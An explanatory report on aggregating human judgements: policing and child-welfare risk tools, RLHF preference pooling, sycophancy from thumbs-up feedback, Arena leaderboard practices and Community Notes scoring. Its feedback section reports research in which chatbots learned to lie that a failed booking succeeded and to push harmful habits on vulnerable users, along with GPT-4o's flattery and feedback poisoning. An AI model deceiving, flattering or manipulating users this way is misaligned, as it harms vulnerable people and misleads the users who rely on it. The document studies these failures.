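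Whether real systems behave like the urn depends on the data they use. PredPol's makers have said that they don't use arrests or drug offences. In a field experiment in Pittsburgh, about 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, according to Akpinar and colleagues' summary, and serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. So few arrests could contribute little to a feedback loop. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes the experiment, warns that loops are still possible with victimless crimes such as drug offences, where police have more choice about whom to arrest.

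### More crime or more trust?

In Colombia, people report 45% of crimes in Bogotá but only 16% in rural areas, and mistrust of the police is one of the main reasons victims give for not reporting. A reform that made people trust the police more could therefore raise recorded crime without any change in actual crime. For this reason, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, tracks crimes and reports separately.

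Police records alone can't show whether crime is under-reported in an area. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, 2026) divided Mexico City into 1,058 areas and analysed 1.8 million crime records to find areas whose records differed from those of otherwise similar areas, for example in the timing of incidents. According to the paper, an unusual area might have under-reporting, different policing or different crime, and investigators would need outside evidence to find out which.

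Victim surveys ask people directly about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they called the police. If recorded crime rises but the survey shows no increase, people are probably reporting more or police are recording more. Comparing residents' calls with the crimes officers found themselves would help to separate the effect of residents' trust in the police from the effect of police surveillance. Police may also decline to record a complaint, so calls are better evidence of people's willingness to report than the crime database is.

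### Child welfare hotlines

In child welfare, a complaint can lead to an investigation of the family and sometimes the removal of a child. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the tool condenses hundreds of items from public records into one risk score. Workers see the score alongside what the caller said, and guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

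The hotline influences both the inputs to such a tool and the outcome it predicts. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes data from about 80,000 Allegheny calls, with records from child protection, mental health, and drug and alcohol services. The developers wanted to predict future harm to the child, which they measured partly by whether somebody referred the child again.

Suppose two children face the same danger at home, but one has a 30% chance of a new referral each year and the other 15%, because the first child's family has more contact with people who might report it. Over two years, their chances of at least one new referral are 51% and 28%. A model that estimated these chances perfectly would rate the first child as nearly twice as risky, and later referrals would seem to confirm that rating.

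The evidence on racial disparities in Allegheny is more favourable to the tool than this reasoning suggests. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024) compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report that both studies found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions, though the effects on children's welfare were less clear. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the reduction in disparities.

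Another study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' decisions with those based on the score alone and found that the workers reduced racial disparities. The county then questioned how the researchers had selected referrals. In some cases the agency was already working with the family, so the worker had no choice about investigating. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) describes the new data the county supplied to identify those cases.

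Both findings can be true, because workers using the tool could treat Black and white families more equally than workers did without it or than the tool would have alone.

### A randomised trial

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in another American county, in a trial of 4,681 cases that randomized whether workers could see a family's score. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. Placement is also the agency's own decision, so a tool trained on it can learn past bias. But Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which don't depend on anyone calling the hotline again.

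Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although workers investigated the same share of families overall. Workers without the tool investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for risk. They investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often when they had the tool, and the researchers saw no clear increase in harm to those children. Gaps in harm between racial and income groups also halved, but those changes were not statistically significant. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the results for them are tentative.

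The workers didn't simply follow the score. Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, and notes from team meetings suggest that the tool drew attention to changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse and less equal than those of workers who could consult it. The trial therefore supports giving the score to a team that can question it more strongly than it supports an automatic rule.

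About three quarters of referrals in this county came from people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. A family's number of referrals therefore depends partly on how often it meets such people. Comparing referrals by source with children's later injuries could help show whether a group with more referrals suffers more harm or just gets more scrutiny. The trial included only families that somebody had already reported. Hospital records also cover children whom nobody has reported, so researchers could use those records to look for harm that the hotline misses.

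## What do chatbots learn when people's preferences are pooled?

Chatbot developers also pool people's judgements, usually by asking which of two answers is better. They first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, then have it write two answers to each question for people to compare. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

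This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model normally receives the question and the answer, with no information about who made the comparison. If two groups of people want different answers, each answer still gets a single score.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that someone prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

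Here r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' scores, and e is about 2.718. The chance of choosing A depends only on the gap between the scores, and it is 50% when they are equal. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. If 60% of people choose A, the odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and the fitted gap is ln(1.5), about 0.41.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared opinion. The gap it learns between answers A and B would be the same whether 60% of people firmly preferred A and 40% firmly preferred B, or everybody saw little difference and leaned slightly towards A.

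### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

If developers trained a chatbot only to get the highest score, it would always give answer A, even if just 51% of people preferred it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this example to show why training needs some restraint. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which also makes it harder for the chatbot to exploit flaws in the reward model. Training then maximises

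average score − β × distance from the starting model

The penalty weight β sets how strongly the starting model holds the chatbot back. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the chatbot's answers, of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability). If training finds the best possible solution, then

odds of giving A rather than B = starting odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

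Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1. The odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives A about 98% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other majorities and penalty weights.

| People who prefer A | Chatbot gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
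| 70% | 70% | 84% | More than 99.9% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, "preference collapse". A better reward model wouldn't prevent it, because the calculation already assumes that the scores match people's preferences exactly. The starting model can also add bias. If it gave A four times as often as B, the chatbot would give A 86% of the time even with β at 1. Stopping training early reduces the effect, but more training would still move the chatbot toward the same lopsided result.

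Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, which grows as an answer becomes less likely. In theory, the chatbot would then give A 60% of the time whatever the starting odds. In tests on two small language models, a version of this reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's answers and the reward model's preferences by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B.

Matching the split isn't clearly better for users, though. If 60% of people prefer A and the chatbot always gives A, 60% get the answer they prefer. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, people get their preferred answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching helps the minority at the majority's expense. Variety matters more when one person asks many questions, or when millions of people get the same view of a disputed issue.

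### How the majority's favourite can lose

When there are more than two answers, the one most people like best doesn't always get the highest score. Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each answer would win a comparison.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
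| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is the first choice of 60% of people and beats both rivals, but B has the highest average win rate. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each answer, it would give B about 95% of the time after training.

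Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this kind of fitting always ranks answers by their average win rate. The Borda count produces the same ranking. Under this voting rule, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter places lower. An and Du (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up using this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

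The Borda count favours compromise. In this example, B wins because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Pooling here helps the minority, whose first choice is B. But the same rule can favour a bland answer that nobody minds over a distinctive one that many people love and some dislike.

A seemingly minor step in preparing the data can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the comparisons of each pair of answers to a single majority label, as dataset makers do with toxicity ratings. Fitting scores to those labels ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, a method called the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins.

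Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student could miss the chance to go to college. Comparisons record only which answer someone chose, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from them. They also warn that giving strong preferences more weight is risky, because the people with the strongest preferences may be extremists.

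### When the Borda result applies

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a separate, unconstrained score for every answer. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. But in a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted scores agreed closely with the Borda count.

The Borda count averages over rivals, so its result depends on which rivals people see. Suppose the language model also writes three paraphrases of A, and people are evenly split between any two versions of A. Each version of A now has an average win rate of 54% and B's average falls to 52%, so A wins even though nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often write many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but developers must then decide how similar two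 answers have to be to count as duplicates.

A real reward model uses one neural network to score all answers, so it can't adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The proof uses a simplified model and specially constructed preferences, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

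Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's preference on every pair of answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This can happen even if each person is consistent. All three answers have an average win rate of 50%, so they get equal scores, as if nobody had a preference. The paper also cites a proof that the standard method follows the majority on every pair if only one person judges each pair. The Borda result is therefore a good guide to what pooling tends to do, but it doesn't describe every training run.

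Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't use scores. It trains a chatbot to do as well as possible in comparisons against any rival chatbot. In the example with A, B and C, the chatbot would always give A, because A beats both of the others, but this does nothing for the 40% who rank A last. The method is better suited to the three-way cycle, where the chatbot would give each answer a third of the time.

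People can also manipulate the Borda count. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. A paid annotator has little reason to do this, but an organised group that cared about a chatbot's political answers might.

### Whose preferences are in the data?

Most collections of comparisons contain little information about the people who made them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an exception and has become a common source for research on this question. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 recruited participants born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about their background and values. They then wrote an opening message, rated answers from up to four models, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Many of the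 conversations were deliberately about values or controversial subjects.

The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. For the United States and Britain, Kirk and colleagues also recruited samples that roughly matched the census.

They used these samples to test what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. In the American sample, models chosen by 100 randomly drawn men tended to serve the whole sample less well than models chosen by 100 people drawn from everyone. Models chosen by 100 white people served the whole sample better than those chosen by a representative 100, but served non-white people worse.

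No model pleased everybody. When the most popular one appeared among four, American participants ranked it first about 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Small samples also gave unstable results. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the collective favourite varied a lot among the top ten models, so some apparent differences between groups may be due to chance.

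### Does changing the raters change the chatbot?

PRISM's participants compared finished models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) examines whether raters influence a model during training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions involving gender, then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

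Models trained on women's ratings wrote answers that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

This doesn't mean that Black or conservative participants wanted less emotionally aware chatbots. They had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white or liberal participants did, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, and its scores may fit one group's idea of emotional awareness better than another's. People within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 (Krippendorff's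 alpha).

The method of combining ratings mattered more than which group supplied them. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points for majority labels. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging the ratings, which keeps some information about how strongly people objected, cut toxicity by 23 points. The results show that majority labels discard useful information, but lower toxicity doesn't show that a model serves minorities better.

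Another approach is to make the raters resemble the population that will use the chatbot. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) took comparisons from 1,394 PRISM participants and tried to match the adult population of the United States on seven traits, including age, religion and education. One version drew a panel of 145 people by lottery, as organisers do for a citizens' assembly, and trained only on that panel's comparisons. Another used everyone's comparisons but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn.

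The researchers tested Llama models on 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that a separate group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 judged which answers followed the principles best. With the largest model, the weighted version beat the version trained on everyone equally in 52.0% of comparisons, and the panel version beat it in 61.8%.

The 61.8% probably overstates the benefit of representation. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, the panel method has the same training objective as the weighted one. The panel's extra advantage must therefore come from something other than representation, such as which panel the lottery happened to draw. Training also used each of the panel's comparisons about 20 times, but each comparison in the full data only twice. When the researchers shortened the panel's training so that the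 models changed by similar amounts, the order of the results stayed the same but the gaps shrank.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the American part of PRISM, yet the panel's version beat one trained on PRISM's own representative American sample. The 52.0% figure is better evidence for reweighting and suggests a real but small effect. An AI judge made every decision, so Sana and colleagues can't say whether Americans themselves would notice the difference.

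### Separate reward models for groups

Reweighting still produces one score per answer. A group-aware system instead divides annotators by background or patterns of choices, and fits a reward model to each group. In the example with A, B and C, one reward model would rank A first and the other B. The developer could then show users both answers, let them choose a model, or look for an answer that both groups accept.

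Each group needs enough comparisons to train on, and somebody has to decide which groups to include. Demographic group may also be a poor predictor of people's preferences, as it was of annotators' labels. Halpern and colleagues avoid choosing groups in advance by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split in preferences in the data.

A reward model can estimate how much people disagree even when nobody recorded who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to produce a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of the prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring answers by the low end of the new model's range cut this to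 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

That caution makes sense when some annotators are judging safety. But on political or cultural questions, always choosing the answer with the best worst-case score could make a chatbot avoid anything a minority dislikes.

### Personalised reward models

A developer can go further and estimate each user's preferences. Training a full reward model for every user would take far too much data, so researchers train a few shared scoring functions and give each user a set of weights:

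user's score = w₁ × first shared score + w₂ × second shared score + …

If one shared score favoured short answers and another favoured warm ones, a user in a hurry might have a weight of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Real shared scores are rarely this easy to interpret. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites research in which about ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights.

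In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a personalised chatbot can give both groups what they want. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% on one benchmark over models without personalisation.

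The argument for personalisation is strongest for matters of style, such as length or technical detail. On political questions, a chatbot that learns what each user likes to hear may reinforce existing views or become better at manipulating people. The developer also has to store users' preferences, and has no record of them for new users. Gârbacea proposes limits on personalisation, with safety rules that apply to everyone. But people disagree about those rules too, so developers would still have to combine their views to set the limits.

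Some decisions also need a single answer for everybody, such as whether a forum should remove a post. Freedman suggests a "jury" of personalised reward models for these cases. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. People can inspect the jury and the rule, which they can't easily do with a pooled reward model.

Somebody still has to choose the voting rule and the jury. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes. In the example with A, B and C, it would pick A, whereas the Borda count picks B. Freedman found that changing the rule or the jury could substantially change the outcome, but the experiments used simulated annotators, with invented moral outlooks for different centuries.

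### When several answers are acceptable

People who choose different answers may be happy with either and pick one only because the form requires it, so their choices don't necessarily reflect conflicting values. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions, with three answers per question. Three people judged the answers to each question and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority.

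In one of the paper's examples, someone asks when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963 when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both dates can be reasonable answers, but if a reward model strongly favours one, users don't see the other.

The 79% is weak evidence that cultural differences like this are common, though. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues have shown that people often accept several answers, but the 79% can't establish why.

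If almost everyone finds both A and B acceptable, a chatbot that gives A 98% of the time offers less variety but still gives most people an acceptable answer. If 40% of people find A offensive, the same chatbot offends them almost every time. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of preferences people hold and how common each kind is. Developers could also ask whether each answer is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did, before asking which is better.

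## What do thumbs-up buttons, public votes and note ratings measure?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT because it flattered users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A click records how a user felt about an answer at that moment, if they felt strongly enough to click.

People who click may also want different things from people who don't. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like candid answers and 400 like flattering ones. If 2% of the first group and 6% of the second click the thumbs-up on answers they like, candid answers get 12 clicks and flattering ones get 24, although most users prefer candour.

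### How much of the flattery came from the clicks?

OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, which was longer and more cautious, said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new signal from clicks, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift.

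That makes the clicks a plausible contributor, but OpenAI did not establish how much they contributed. It could have measured their effect by training the same update without them and comparing the two models, but it reports no such test. OpenAI says the clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

There is better evidence that the checks before launch failed. The small user trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that clicks rewarded. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. The company has since promised to test for flattery and to let such concerns block a launch even when the user trial goes well.

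### Models that learn whom to flatter

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking system returned an error. Users reacted badly to being told about the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

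In another setting, simulated users asked for something like therapy. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Background information about these few suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

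If the chatbot gave harmful advice to every vulnerable user, 98% of its conversations would still look fine, so an average over all users would hardly show the harm. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of booking one.

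The study involved no real people. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, so the study shows what a model can learn from such users, but not how many of them there are.

### What real users' clicks reward

Meta has since published evidence from real users. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the chatbot characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up, and found several reasons not to train a chatbot directly on those predictions:

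- Users rarely clicked when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but did click on the final answer. The predictions therefore favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. The predictions therefore favoured flattery, as OpenAI's clicks had.
- The balance of positive and negative clicks differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could predict clicks by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.

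Nie and colleagues don't quantify these effects. Because of them, Meta used the predictions only to help select training examples and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. Those annotators were still choosing the more engaging answer, because Meta's goal was to get people to chat more.

Users can also misuse feedback deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model repeat false information to everyone.

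### How anonymous votes become a ranking

Public voting sites also depend on volunteers. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena before taking its current name. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that met strong opponents. Arena instead fits scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use, and puts them on a scale borrowed from chess:

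chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them, ties aside. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the weekly rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 points and the rest of the top ten within 15 points of it. By the same formula, the leader has only a 52% chance of beating a model 15 points behind. The top two were 2 points apart, with margins of error of 4 or 5 points, so the votes could not show which was better.

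More votes shrink the margin of error in LMArena's ranking. The site has told visitors that more voting makes the ranking more "representative", but this is true only if the votes bring in people who were missing. Anybody with a browser can vote, and the data the site shares isn't linked to individuals, so researchers can't use it to check whether voters resemble chatbot users in general. Nor can they use it to check whether men and women, or programmers and nurses, would rank the models differently.

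### Do voters reward flattery and style?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with them. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims. In 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28% of the time, less agreeable 20% of the time and equally agreeable otherwise. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time.

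Some of that preference is reasonable, because a chatbot should agree with somebody who is right. The researchers therefore looked separately at mistaken claims. When the mistake was about morals or relationships, such as insisting that a friend owed the voter an apology, the gap between "more agreeable" and "less agreeable" winners rose from 9 to 23 percentage points.

Two other datasets suggest that volunteering isn't the whole explanation. Paid crowd workers who compared answers for the AI company Anthropic had an overall gap of 11 points, slightly larger than that of Arena's voters, but a gap of only 3 points on mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In a third dataset, designed to capture different values in five countries, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. These results show that human feedback doesn't always train models to flatter, but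 they can't isolate the effect of who judged, because the questions, models and instructions also differed between the datasets.

Length and formatting can also win votes. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It said voters chose impressive-looking answers over correct ones. Surge AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its own staff decided which answers were correct.

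LMArena accepts that style affects votes and describes splitting preferences into parts such as tone, formatting and helpfulness. The usual method is to add a term for style to the scoring formula. Suppose a model's answers are always longer than its rivals' and win 60% of votes. If the longer answer also wins 60% of the time between models that are otherwise equal, length explains the whole advantage and the model has no lead after the adjustment. But some long answers win because they contain something useful, and the adjustment removes part of that advantage too.

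Arena has used the same method on two other biases, adding a term for each. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

### Testing many versions in private

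In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's practices in testing, showing and retiring models distorted the ranking and favoured a few large companies. They combined records of about two million votes with data they collected from the site. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and keep the results private. Meta had 27 such models on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. A company can gain by testing many versions and publishing only the best.

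A company that tests many versions of a model can get a high score by luck. If 27 identical versions each receive a score with a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above their true level. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in Arena, and they scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't really differ, but a company can still benefit from the error by publishing only the higher score.

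A model's gain from luck shrinks once new people vote on the released version. Arena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and less as more votes arrived. The critics took their figures from a simulation and reported them inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and the size of the gain depends directly on that choice. Still, 11 points would matter in a ranking where the top ten models are within 15 points of each other.

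A company can also find the version that voters really do like best, and that gain doesn't fade. Before Llama 4's release, Meta entered a version that was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The Decoder reported that the version Meta released to the public did significantly worse. Arena sees tuning a model to millions of people's preferences as a good thing, but whether it is depends on how far a quick vote between two answers reflects what people need from a chatbot.

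### Unequal access to votes

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Each appearance gives the model's owner another visitor's question to learn from. Arena said it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

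In one experiment, researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is judged by a language model, not by human voters. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps a model with questions like Arena's, but it doesn't measure how far the model would rise in the public ranking.

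The two sides also disputed the share of votes that went to models anyone can download. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and said the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama, whose makers publish the model but not everything used to build it. In the revised paper, the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains.

Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it had officially listed only 47 as retired. This can make scores less reliable, because the Bradley-Terry method relies on shared opponents to compare two models that were never paired directly.

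### What Arena has changed

Arena adopted some of the critics' proposals. In its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, Arena promises a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for scores that were high by luck, provided the new votes outweigh the old ones.

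Arena still lets companies test any number of versions and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score. Willison also wanted to see the unpublished scores, because they would show how many attempts a company needed to produce a winner.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which gives outsiders a stronger reason to want the private results.

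Some of its newer rankings depend less on votes. Since June 2026, one has ranked AI agents by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to correct the agent. These signals are flawed too. Until September, one score counted only how well an agent fixed a mistake after a user complained, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit.

### A voting rule for divided crowds

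Arena adds terms to its formula to remove the influence of style and position. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, similarly adjusts for raters' viewpoints. Volunteers write short notes to go under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives X's model of how people rate notes:

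predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model represents the viewpoint of each rater and each note as a position on a line with zero in the middle. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the predicted rating is higher. The program has no data on what raters believe, so it infers the positions from who tends to agree with whom, by searching for the values that best fit all the ratings. X shows a note to everyone if its quality term is at least 0.40 and marks it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. It marks notes in between "needs more ratings" and keeps them hidden.

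Suppose 80 raters belong to a camp at +1 on the line and 20 to a camp at −1. The general level is 0.2, and no rater is unusually lenient. All 100 rate the same two notes as helpful or not helpful.

| Note | Large camp: helpful | Small camp: helpful | Everyone: helpful | Viewpoint term | Quality term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| Second | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.025 | 0.525 | Shown |

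The first note has an average rating of 0.9 in one camp and 0.1 in the other. The model can fit these ratings with a quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike, because 74% of raters found each helpful, but X's rule hides the first note, which only the larger camp likes.

The protection depends on where zero falls. In the example it lies midway between the camps, so each camp has equal weight whatever its size. If the program placed the larger camp at +0.5 and the smaller at −1.5, the first note's quality would be 0.5 and X would show it. The real program has to estimate these positions, often from few ratings. In the system's first data, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), half of all notes had four ratings or fewer.

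### Why many notes stay hidden

With so few ratings, a note could seem excellent by chance. X guards against this with a penalty that pulls quality terms towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness:

estimated quality = quality in the real ratings × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

By this formula, the second note in the example would need 29 ratings before its estimate reached 0.40. A slightly less popular note, with a quality of 0.45, would need 72. X recalculates the scores every hour, but a false post can spread widely before enough people have rated a good note on it.

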